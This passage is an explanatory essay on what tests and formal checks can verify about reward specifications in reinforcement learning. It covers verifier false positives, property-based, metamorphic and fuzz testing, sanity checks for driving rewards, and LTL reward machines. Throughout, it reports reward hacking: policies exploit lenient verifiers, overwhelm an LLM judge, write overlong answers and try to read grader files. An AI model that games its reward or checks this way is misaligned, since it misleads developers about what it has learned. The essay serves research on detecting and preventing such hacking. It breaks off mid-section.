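# What tests and formal checks can and cannot verify about reward specifications

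## What a reward specification is and what can be checked about it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system produces an output, a scoring rule gives that output a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The *reward specification* is the scoring rule. It may be a few lines of hand-written code, a suite of software tests, a logical formula, or a second AI model trained to imitate human judgements.

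The reward specification exists before training starts, so developers can examine it in advance, as they would any other software. They can run tests on it, prove theorems about it, or look for behavior that it scores wrongly. But "the reward passed its checks" can mean several different things, some of them much weaker than the phrase suggests.

### How a reward steers training

Researchers call the system in training the *policy*, because formally it is a rule for choosing: given a situation, it assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model the situation is a prompt and the action, in the simplest description, is a whole reply. Training tries to maximise the average reward,

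J(π) = E[R(x, y)],

where x is a prompt from the training set, y is a reply that the policy π samples for it, and R is the *reward function*, which turns the pair into a number. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, reduces the procedure to a loop: sample several answers to each of several questions, adjust the model towards the correct ones, and repeat with the same questions. The word "correct" hides an assumption. The algorithm has access only to the score, and it moves the model towards whatever scored well.

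For open-ended tasks, such as explaining an idea in economics, developers usually train a *reward model* to supply the score. As Lambert explains, the usual kind learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. It gives each reply a score r, and the difference between two scores predicts which reply people would choose. The predicted probability that they prefer reply 1 to reply 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so a two-point lead corresponds to a probability of about 88%.

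Developers can do without the forecast when a program can check the answer. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, uses a *verifier*, a program (sometimes a model) that checks each output and returns the reward, typically 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the term, recalls that the method was originally going to be called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name fits less well for tasks such as coding, where many different answers can be right and only a check is available. In Lambert's mathematics example, the model must find the sum of the primes below 20, and the verifier compares the extracted answer with 77. In the coding example, the model must write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the verifier tests whether it returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that returns 55 for the input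 10 and returns any other input unchanged would pass all three of these illustrative tests.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, recommends verifiers wherever the task permits them. A program gives the same score every time, takes very little compute, and performs a known computation that developers can reason about. A reward model is an approximation, and the policy can find its errors. The Fibonacci tests have all the advantages of a program, yet they accept the wrong function every time.

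### A checker for "17 + 25"

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 + 25?" and the verifier gives a reward of 1 if "42" appears anywhere in the reply. Its developer writes two unit tests, which check that the reply "42" earns the reward and the reply "41" does not. Both tests pass. But the verifier also rewards "42, no, 58", where the final answer is wrong, as well as "420" and a reply that lists every number from 1 to 100. It gives no reward for the correct reply "forty-two".

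The *true reward* is what the designer wants, a right answer. The rule about a pair of digits is the *proxy reward*, the computable stand-in used in training. The gap between the two is an old problem in reinforcement learning. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting "powerups" instead of following the track. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, and they prove that few proxies are unhackable when any policy is allowed.

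A *false positive* is a wrong output that the reward specification accepts, like the list of numbers. A *false negative* is a correct output that it rejects, like "forty-two". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, uses r* for the intended reward and r̃ for the reward the verifier actually gives. The false-positive rate is P(r̃ = 1 | r* = 0), the share of wrong outputs that earn the reward, and the false-negative rate is P(r̃ = 0 | r* = 1), the share of correct outputs that do not.

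Both rates are defined only for a particular population of outputs. If an untrained model gives 100 wrong replies to the sum and two have the form "42, no, 58", the checker's false-positive rate is 2%. If 60 of 100 wrong replies have that form after some training, the rate is 60%, even though the checker is the same.

A false positive leads to *exploitation* if training makes the wrongly rewarded outputs more frequent. This can start in a single step of Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common algorithm. As Gupta and Joshi describe it, the algorithm samples a group of replies to the same prompt, then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three of eight replies are "42", one is the list of numbers, which the checker wrongly accepts, and four are other wrong answers. The rewards are four ones and four zeros, with a mean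 of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The normalized reward is therefore +1 for each accepted reply and −1 for each rejected one, so training encourages the list as much as it encourages each correct reply.

Whether listing then becomes the usual behavior depends on the policy. A model that adds correctly 60% of the time gets more reward by listing (1) than by trying to add (0.6 on average). A model that already answers "42" every time gets a reward of 1 and never produces a list for training to reinforce.

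Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) make the same separation formally in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, for a verifier that accepts every correct reply and some wrong ones. For any prompt, the accepted replies form two sets, correct replies and accepted errors. If the verifier stays fixed, both sets do too, and training changes only the policy's probability of giving a correct reply, p_G, and its probability of giving an accepted error, p_H. The average reward is p_G + p_H. If p_G falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while p_H rises from 0 to 0.65, the reward rises from 0.6 to 0.95, and a developer who watches only the reward curve would think the run was successful.

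An exploit similar to the list of numbers has occurred in training. In preliminary experiments for *ZeroSearch* (2025), a project that trains language models to search for information, a reward for matching the reference answer led the policy to write excessively long answers, which raised the chance of including the right one. *ZeroSearch* switched to an F1 score, which divides twice the number of words shared with the reference by the combined length of answer and reference. Under F1, the list of a hundred numbers would earn 2/101, about 0.02, but "42, no, 58" would still earn 2/4, half the full reward. F1 can also need another safeguard. *GRASP* (2026), another project on search, caps the answer reward at 0.25 for any response with more than ten answer tags, to stop the policy from offering many candidates at once.

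### Three questions about a reward

When somebody reports that a reward specification passed a check, the check may have answered any of these questions, or part of one:

1. *Conformance*: does the code do what its specification says, that is, does it follow the written statement of the rule?
2. *Intent*: does that written rule capture what the designer wants?
3. *Robustness to training*: do both still hold on the outputs that a trained policy will produce?

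Whether the "17 + 25" checker fails on conformance or on intent depends on the rule its developer wrote down. If the rule is "reward the reply if 42 appears anywhere in it", the code conforms. One could prove this for every possible reply, but the proof would be of little use because the rule itself misses the intent. If the rule is "reward the reply if its final answer is 42", it is much closer to the intent, but the code breaks it by rewarding "42, no, 58". The two unit tests miss this error because they only show how the checker treats the strings "42" and "41", neither of which contains more than one number. In many projects, presumably, nobody writes the rule down, and the code is its own specification. Conformance is then trivial, and the only remaining question is whether the code matches the intent.

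Intent is harder to determine than the example suggests. Suppose a reply reads "17 and 25 are both odd, so the sum is 42". The answer is right, but the argument doesn't establish it. Gupta and Joshi point out that choosing the intended reward is already a decision, because a right answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning. Inspecting the checker's code can't settle whether the designer wanted valid reasoning or only a right answer.

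Tightening the rule can fix one error and introduce another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a stricter checker for mathematical answers. It takes the last answer inside a "boxed" marker or, failing that, the text after "final answer:" or "answer:", and requires an exact match with the reference. This checker rejects "42, no, 58" and the list, but it also rejects a plain "42", which has no marker. The textbook then adds a format bonus of 0.2 if the words "Step" or "Therefore" occur, and 0.3 if the reply has any marked answer. As a result, the wrong reply "Therefore, answer: 58" earns 0.5 and a plain "42" earns nothing. A designer might accept that in order to teach the format early on. But few people would rank the replies that way if asked what they wanted from an arithmetic tutor, even though the code conforms to its description throughout.

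Robustness to training depends on how the checker scores outputs that the model has not yet produced. A developer could sample a thousand replies from the untrained model and find that the checker scores every one correctly, but still not learn how it scores lists of numbers, because the untrained model never wrote one. In reinforcement learning experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions. These strings overwhelmed the language model that judged part of the task, so it approved outputs that it should have rejected. The developers fixed the problem by adding a check on style, after training had revealed it.

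Gupta and Joshi observe that almost every published error rate comes from a fixed set of outputs. They cite one verifier that worked without reference answers. The share of wrong outputs it correctly rejected fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing them grew stronger. That measurement comes from outside reinforcement learning, so it suggests a risk for training but doesn't establish that the same drop happens there.

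### Verification and validation

Engineers made a similar distinction long before language models. NASA's systems engineering handbook defines *verification* as proof that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and *validation* as showing that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, a textbook, credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with summarizing the two in 1984 as "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?" A product can pass one and fail the other. NASA warns that some systems complete verification but then fail in a critical phase of validation, which causes delay and extensive rework.

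Checking conformance is verification in this sense, and checking intent is validation. Checking robustness to training is also validation, because the definition of validation includes the intended environment, which for a reward specification is the training run. This environment is unusual by engineering standards because the policy drifts towards whatever is rewarded, including what is rewarded by mistake. The vacuum and vibration that a spacecraft part must survive don't adapt to the part's weaknesses in this way. Testing a reward specification in its intended environment would therefore require outputs that only the training run can produce, which makes it hard to do before training.

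The verifier in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) checks the policy's outputs. Engineers use "verification" to mean checking a system against its specification, which here would mean checking the verifier itself. A verifier can pass that check and still reward the wrong thing.

### Four ways to check in advance

Developers have four main ways of checking a reward specification before training, and each bears on different questions.

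- Unit tests pair a few chosen outputs with the reward that each should earn, and so check conformance on those outputs and, if the developer chose the rewards with the real task in mind, intent on the same few.
- Property-based tests state a general rule, for instance that appending "no, 58" to an accepted reply must cost it the reward, and try it on many generated inputs, which extends the check of conformance from hand-picked cases to a broad sample.
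- A formal specification states the desired behaviour in a logic with exact meaning, so that a machine can settle conformance for every case the logic covers, while intent stays with whoever wrote the formula.
- Attacks on reward models search for outputs that the model scores highly and people judge to be bad, which tests intent directly and gives a partial preview of robustness, because training is also a search for high scores.

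All four are weakest on robustness to training. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) attacks verifiers with automatically generated wrong answers, but concedes that these do not represent the full range of outputs a trained language model would produce. Ray also notes that a false-positive rate of zero applies only to the generated cases.

### Where researchers disagree

Researchers disagree about how often checked rewards are wrong. Lambert writes that most RLVR setups for mathematics and code do not use a reward model because "the models are robust to over-optimization in these domains". *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the rewards from deterministic checkers as "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy". Some measurements support this. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers but accepted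 no wrong ones.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software. An AI attacker tried to write code changes that passed each task's tests but behaved differently from the *gold patch*, the fix accepted as correct. It succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks. A stronger attacker succeeded on 57.8% of the same tasks with the same tests, and Rajan concludes that such a rate depends on both the tests and the attacker.

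Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Rajan counts tasks for which at least one wrong solution passes when somebody looks for it, while the MATH-500 figure counts replies a model happened to give. The "17 + 25" checker is broken by Rajan's measure, but its error rate by the other measure might be close to zero, as long as the model it scores rarely hedges and never makes lists.

Researchers also disagree about when training exploits the errors that remain. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small code-writing models on 250 programming tasks, once with the original tests (about three per task) and once with a replacement set of about a hundred per task. The original tests rewarded much incorrect code and inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But after 400 training steps, the two versions of the main model differed by only 0.20 points on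 tasks outside the training set, and the share of wrongly rewarded code had not grown. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which researchers rigged the checker to reward the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

Both outcomes can occur in a single setup. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports on the same policy trained for 150 steps against each of several weakened verifiers, while an exact verifier separately scored every output. Three kinds of failure appeared and one kind of weakness did no harm, but none of this was visible in the training reward. One failure was similar to the list of numbers. When asked to name the features behind a decision, the policy cited eight although only three determined it, which made the cited set trivially sufficient.

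Gupta and Joshi think that most of these results can be explained by whether the policy can find and reproduce the error, and less by the raw error rate. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

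## The case for testing rewards like software

The reward in most RLVR projects is a program, often a short one. It can go wrong in the same ways as any other program that parses text, and programmers have decades of practice in finding such mistakes. Finding them before training takes little work, because a developer can test a reward by making up an output, calling the scoring function and checking the score, without a model or a training run. Ray ran every experiment in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* in plain Python on a local machine. A developer who finds a mistake only after training has to fix the reward and pay for another training run.

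This argument depends only on many rewards containing mistakes that a few hours of testing would expose and training would not. It holds even if testing can't prove a reward correct.

### Mistakes that training hides

A training curve is not a reliable way to spot a broken reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a curve can look very good because the reward accidentally leaks information about the future, so it recommends testing the reward and the other components separately before training. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an earlier project, RLMutation, planted faults in reinforcement learning programs and found that comparing average rewards misses some of them, because two runs of the same program differ by chance.

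Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, found several such mistakes in their own code. Their benchmark trains agents to send electric cars to charging stations in simulations of two Moroccan cities. The reward included a term for the detour to the station. The code had already scaled the distance to between 0 and 1 for the neural network, but the reward function divided it by 10,000 again. A term that should have reached 1 came out at about 0.0001, so two of the agents learned with almost no signal about detours. A simpler agent, which received the distance in metres, had the full signal. Elsewhere, a penalty that should have applied once per event applied at every time step, and a count of rejected vehicles was 125 times too high. The simulations still finished normally with plausible results.

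A unit test that scored the longest possible detour and checked that the term equals 1 would have caught the detour mistake. Generic checks would have missed it because 0.0001 is a valid number, so a useful test depends on somebody knowing what this particular reward should be. *Detecting Silent Faults* makes a similar point about checks for out-of-range or undefined values, which would pass a reward that is out of date or wrongly rounded.

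Moumni and colleagues did not isolate how much the detour mistake changed the agents' behavior. They turned their experience into an eight-item checklist. When they later regenerated their results, three of the checks caught two new defects, but the checklist did not cover three others.

### From single examples to general rules

In coding tasks built from real bug reports, the reward is a test suite. The usual check requires the suite as a whole to fail on the code before the fix and pass once the gold patch, the accepted solution, is applied. If the suite passes before the fix, a policy can earn the reward by changing nothing. If it fails afterwards, even the accepted solution earns no reward. The check rules out both errors, but it covers only two programs, and a policy will submit others. Rajan, whose audit found wrong patches that pass, notes that pipelines for single-function tasks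 similarly validate generated tests against reference solutions.

Property-based tests cover more ground, because a library generates the outputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. Consider again the stricter mathematics reward from *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with its exact match and its format bonus. A developer might require four properties of it:

1. *Contradictory final answers earn nothing.* If a reply marks two different numbers as its final answer, the reward is 0.
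2. *A wrong answer never outscores a right one.* For the same prompt, every reply with a wrong final answer earns less than every reply with the right one.
3. *Notation doesn't matter.* Replacing the final answer with an equal one, such as 42 with 42.0, leaves the reward unchanged.
4. *A near miss is a miss.* Adding 1 to a correct final answer costs the reply its reward for correctness.

Going by its description, this reward would break the first three properties and satisfy only the fourth. It checks only the last boxed answer, so a reply that boxes 58 and then 42 gets full marks. The format bonus lets a wrong reply outscore a plain "42", and requiring an exact match with "42" rules out "42.0". The designer may accept some of these failures, but writing the properties down forces a decision that the code leaves implicit. The exercise therefore partly tests what the designer intends, as well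 as whether the code conforms.

The third property is an example of *metamorphic testing*, in which the tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the output. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, give the example of a database query, where loosening the conditions should not reduce the number of results. The tester can detect a bug this way without knowing the right answer to either query. This also works for rewards, since it may be hard to say what score an essay deserves but easy to say that a trailing space should not change it. Christakis and colleagues use the term *2-safety property* for a rule that takes two runs to check, whereas "Contradictory answers earn nothing" takes only one.

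Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well such tests find bugs by making small deliberate changes to working programs and counting how many of the altered programs, called mutants, the tests caught. The tests covered whole learning problems, of which the reward is one part. They caught at least 90% of the mutants for three quarters of the problems, and generic tests that apply to any problem written with the same library caught almost half of all mutants. Ghaffari (2024), in *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the tests missed 16 of 59 mutants in a pumping problem, and that a common reason for misses across the problems was that the generators did not produce extreme values.

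Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, applied metamorphic testing to four mathematics verifiers used in real projects. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers with 43 transformations, some of which preserve an answer's meaning and some of which change it. Rejecting an answer whose meaning was preserved is a false negative, and accepting one whose meaning was changed is a false positive, so no person or stronger model has to judge the 307,420 resulting verdicts.

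The four verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers, counting only the forms that each was meant to handle. In the default setting of math-verify, a widely used open-source checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause a rejection. These percentages are a poor guide to error rates in training, as Xin acknowledges, because a real policy doesn't produce the rewrites in equal proportions. But they do show that even widely used verifiers can contain ordinary bugs.

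Xin's data also contain a *differential test*, which runs two implementations on the same input and looks for disagreement. Two settings of math-verify disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs, so at least one setting was wrong on each of those pairs. When the correct answer isn't known, a disagreement shows only which cases a person should check.

### Fuzzing rewards with known bugs

*Fuzzing* means running a program on many generated inputs, often malformed, to see what breaks. Ray's study combines it with differential testing. For each of three kinds of task, Ray wrote a deliberately buggy verifier and a stricter one, then ran both on automatically altered answers.

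The bugs are the kind that a hurried programmer might write:

- The mathematics verifiers accept the first number anywhere in the reply, accept an answer with no final-answer marker, ignore contradictory answers, or allow too much numerical error.
- The second task is tool calls, in which a model asks another program to do something, such as schedule an event, by writing a structured request in a format called JSON. The buggy verifiers check only that the required fields exist, or overlook extra fields, duplicate fields and requests buried in other text.
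- The code verifiers run only the visible tests, accept a program that prints the expected text instead of returning it, or lack a time limit.

Each of ten rounds used 120 wrong and 80 correct mathematics answers, 500 wrong tool calls and 100 wrong programs. On average, the buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict verifiers accepted none of them. Ray then added the missing checks one at a time and counted the wrong outputs that were still accepted.

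| Task | Wrong outputs | Accepted at first, then after each added check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 100; 28 with a required final-answer marker; 28 with a contradiction check; 0 with tight number comparison |
| Tool calls | 500 | 437; 374 with the tool's name checked; 187 with argument values; 124 without extra fields; 62 without duplicates; 0 with an exact JSON object |
| Code | 100 | 55; 26 with return values required; 0 with hidden tests |

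This is probably the study's most useful result for a developer, because it shows which repairs matter most. But the result depends heavily on the test cases. The contradiction check removed nothing, presumably because the marker requirement had already handled the contradictory answers in this set. A developer who dropped the check for that reason would have no protection against a reply that uses the required marker for two answers.

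Exploits were easy to find. Ray ran a simple search that queried each verifier without seeing its code, drawing from a fixed pool of answer templates. The search found a wrongly rewarded answer within two queries in 94 of 100 trials for mathematics and 98 of 100 for tool calls, and within four queries in every trial. It found none against the strict verifiers. These results mostly reflect the false-positive rates. If three quarters of the templates in a pool are exploits, two random draws will find at least one about 94% of the time.

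Ray also tested repeated feedback, using a small learning algorithm that raises the probability of whichever templates earn a reward. When the buggy mathematics verifier supplied the reward, the average reward reached 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 17% of the answers. When the strict verifier supplied the reward, the average reward and the share of accepted answers were both 0.91. The experiments involved no language model, so they show how feedback amplifies a bug when the exploits are already among the templates, but not whether a real policy would find them.

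All these bugs were planted, so the 83% figure does not estimate how often working verifiers err. Ray therefore also replayed some of the cases on existing software. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong mathematics answers and rejected none of the 40 correct ones. All ten came from one category, in which the right number appears in the text but the reply never marks it as the final answer. A second verifier, built on the algebra library SymPy, accepted none of the 60 but could parse fewer of the replies (76%, against 90% for Math-verify). A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it could not parse any of them. A report of zero false positives should therefore also give the share of outputs on which the verifier reached a verdict.

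The strict verifier is another program by the same programmer, so agreement with it does not guarantee correctness. Ray acknowledges this, calling the strict verifier an "operational proxy" rather than a proof of correctness. This limitation has little effect on the main false-positive rates, which use labels fixed when Ray designed the cases. It matters more for the learning experiments, where the strict verifier is the only measure of correctness, and for math-verify's ten errors. Ray describes these errors as a mismatch with a stricter rule about what counts as a final answer, and a designer with a more relaxed rule might call some of the ten replies correct.

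A harder problem is that the test cases and the strict verifiers come from the same list of bugs. A verifier written to exclude eleven known mistakes should do well on cases built around those eleven. Ray reworded the cases and the exploits still worked, but rewording doesn't change the underlying bug. The study gives strong evidence that known kinds of bug take little effort to find and remove, but it can't show how many unknown kinds remain.

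### Testing rewards for driving and other control tasks

In control tasks, such as driving a car or moving a robot, the policy usually receives a reward at every time step, and training maximizes the sum, called the *return*. A test must therefore compare whole sequences of behavior, or trajectories. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose eight sanity checks for such rewards and apply them to 19 publications on self-driving cars.

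One check is whether the reward ranks two trajectories the way nearly everyone would. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well for half the trip and then crashes. Nine of the published rewards were described in enough detail to calculate both returns, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

The other two failed the next check, which asks how much risk a reward tolerates. Let G be the return of a trajectory and p the probability of arriving safely. The reward is indifferent between parking and driving when

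G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

Suppose a designer gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 10 for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip, success earns 10, a crash halfway earns 5 − 10 = −5, and staying parked earns 0. This reward passes the first check. But solving the equation gives p = 1/3, which means one successful trip for every two crashes, or one crash every 10 kilometres. Any policy that crashes less often than that scores better than a parked car. To set the limit at one crash per 100,000 kilometres, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 10 to 100,000.

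Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have approved a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, and they accept that road safety is the wrong standard for it. Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty small, because a large one may teach an unskilled policy never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the true reward should reflect the risk people would accept, and that designers can start training with a smaller penalty and raise it as the policy improves.

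Such checks need only arithmetic, and they found serious errors in published work, which is a strong reason to test rewards. The remaining checks require more judgement. They include looking for missing goals, goals counted twice, and bonuses for behavior that merely tends to accompany good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Designers can check whether a learned policy has found a loophole only after training. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of rewards for autonomous driving, objects that checking by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behavior is impractical in a domain this complex. It calls for automatic methods, perhaps starting with programs that generate critical traffic scenarios. The objection is fair for the open-ended checks, but much weaker for arithmetic ones such as the check involving the parked car.

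Many designers instead test a reward by training a policy with it, looking at the result and adjusting the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then examined what trial and error can establish, using a small grid world in which an agent must eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Food and water are in different corners. The true measure of success is the number of time steps without hunger, and the reward assigns one number to each combination of hunger and thirst states.

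Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. Changing one training setting, the discount factor (the weight on future rewards), from 0.99 to 0.8 changed the ranking almost completely. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect on the ranking of 107 rewards written by experts, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. A good result in a trial run is therefore evidence about one combination of reward, algorithm and settings, and only weak evidence about the reward alone.

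Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for the task. For each submission, they computed the best policy under that reward and checked whether it did as well as the best policy under the true measure. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

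One participant's reward function shows how a reward can pass sensible unit tests and still be wrong. The participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, the best state, and −1 to being both, the worst. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and the reverse got −0.35. A test of each state alone would confirm that the best state scores highest and the worst lowest. But rewards add up over time, and the best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at each step. Most participants weighed states one by one in this way, and Booth and colleagues identify the habit as the main cause of invalid rewards. The study covers a single toy task, chosen because its true measure is known. Most real tasks have no exact true measure, so nobody could run the same validity check on them.

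### Replacing the reward with its tests

If designers find it easier to recognise a good trajectory than to assign points to each step, perhaps they should write only the tests. Yu, Wu and Ke (2025) do this for simulated robots in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*. The designer writes *pass-fail tests*, which define success, and *indicative tests*, which return a number as guidance. For a two-legged robot that should run, the pass-fail tests require an upright torso (a cosine of at least 0.9), a torso height of at least 1.2 and a speed of at least 8.

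Training still needs a score, so the algorithm builds one by comparing pairs of trajectories. It prefers the trajectory that passes more tests. If they tie, it prefers the one that passes the harder tests, meaning those that fewer past trajectories passed. If they are still tied, it uses the indicative tests. A neural network learns a return that agrees with these comparisons, and a second network divides the return into rewards for single steps. The designer never has to choose how many points of speed are worth one point of height.

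In the running task, a policy trained on the benchmark's handcrafted reward passed one of the three tests. It was upright (0.97) but too low (1.12) and too slow (6.80). A policy trained with one version of the test-driven method passed two, because it was upright (0.94) and high enough (1.30), but it was also too slow (6.78). The test results show which requirements each policy failed, which a total reward would not.

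Yu and colleagues prove that if the return never ranks a trajectory above one that lies closer to the set of fully passing trajectories, optimising the return doesn't move the policy farther from the policies that always pass. But the algorithm can't measure those distances, so it relies on the pairwise comparisons as a rule of thumb, and the score used in training comes from a learned model that nobody has checked separately. The method also doesn't establish whether the tests capture the task. People still write the tests by hand, and a robot that ran upright at full speed while flailing its arms would pass all three tests.

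### What a run of passes proves

A passed unit test proves that the reward treats one output as expected. Random tests support a broader, statistical claim. Suppose the reward breaks a property on a fraction p of the outputs that a generator produces. The probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

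(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 tests with no failures, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. After 3,000, the bound is 0.1%.

The bound applies only to the distribution that the generator sampled, as Xin's results illustrate. One of the four verifiers accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference, and Xin tested it with answers that were off by one. For reference answers below 10,000, it rejected all 1,081, which on its own would put the failure rate below 0.3%. For reference answers of 10,000 and above, it accepted all 206, because an error of one is then within the 0.01% tolerance. A generator that writes school arithmetic might never produce a number that large, in which case more tests from it would not reveal the bug.

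Gupta and Joshi distinguish *random* errors, which affect correct or incorrect replies regardless of their form, from *systematic* errors, which depend on some feature of the reply, such as its format or a keyword. Random tests measure random errors well, but they measure a systematic error only if the test generator produces the relevant feature often enough. A policy in training may come to produce that feature far more often than any test generator did.

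A result that Yu and colleagues derive for their kind of training shows why. If training starts from a policy π₁ and maximises the reward plus a bonus for keeping its behavior varied, the resulting policy π₂ gives a trajectory τ the probability

π₂(τ) = π₁(τ) · exp(R(τ)/α) / Z,

where R is the return, α is the weight of the bonus and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training multiplies the probability of every output by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

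Suppose the untrained policy solves a hard problem 0.1% of the time, and another 0.3% of its replies are wrong but accepted. Let accepted replies earn 1, rejected replies earn 0, and α be 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of each accepted reply relative to each rejected one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. After training, 74% of the replies are false positives, 25% are correct and 1% are rejected. Even realistic tests, using 1,000 replies drawn from the untrained policy itself, would have had a 5% chance of containing no false positives. The formula describes an ideal optimum that real training may not reach, and on an easy problem most replies would be correct.

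One response to such shifts is to keep testing while the policy trains. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits every one to three days, each covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions across 147 training environments. Some checks tested ordinary invariants, such as that no session ends twice and every reward is finite. Others looked for signs of exploitation, such as attempts to read the grader's files or many sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer earned that score. For the three best sessions in each environment, the auditors also rebuilt the submitted work from its editing history and checked what it actually did.

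## The case for writing rewards in a formal language

A proof covers every case, including those that tests don't sample. Suppose a developer had tried to prove that the verifier with the 0.01% tolerance in Xin's study rejects every answer that is off by one. The proof would require 1 > 0.0001 · n for every reference answer n, which fails once n reaches 10,000. This short calculation reveals a bug that tests on smaller reference answers would miss, no matter how many were run.

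Supporters of formal specification want designers to write the desired behavior as a logical formula and have a program turn it into the whole reward, with a proof that the conversion is right for every possible course of events. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, add that people find it more natural to state a requirement on behavior as a whole than to assign a reward to each step, and that the formula can still be used after training to check the policy independently. A designer who writes a formula never has to set rewards state by state, which is how one of Booth and colleagues' participants ended up rewarding an agent for drinking forever.

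### From an English sentence to a reward machine

An office robot might be given the instruction "fetch coffee, then reach the office, and never step on the plant". *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar running example, in which an agent moves around a grid containing a coffee machine, an office and some breakable decorations.

*Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, describes sequences of events. Its formulas start from *propositions*, which are true or false at each time step, and join them with "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and operators about time:

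- F a means that a is true now or at some later step ("eventually").
- G a means that a is true now and at every later step ("always").
- a U b means that b is true at some step and a is true at every step before it ("until").

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, give the example of balancing a pole on a cart, which is simply G up. The coffee task needs three propositions, c, o and p, for the robot being at the coffee machine, in the office and on the plant. A direct translation is

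F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬p.

The robot reaches the coffee machine, then eventually reaches the office, and is never on the plant. Visiting the office before fetching the coffee is allowed but doesn't count.

Writing the formula brings out an ambiguity in the English. G ¬p forbids the plant forever, including after the delivery. If the designer only cares about the plant until the coffee arrives, the formula should be

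¬p U (c ∧ (¬p U o)),

provided that no square has two labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues' example ends at the delivery, so it matches the second formula. A designer who meant the first would have to keep the robot under observation afterwards.

An *automaton* processes events one at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a few. A *reward machine* is an automaton with a reward on each transition. The reward machine for the second formula needs four states: u₀ (no coffee yet), u₁ (has coffee), "done" and "failed".

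| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | coffee machine | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | plant | failed | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | office | done | 1 |
| u₁ | plant | failed | 0 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

A separate program, the *labelling function*, determines after each move which propositions are true.

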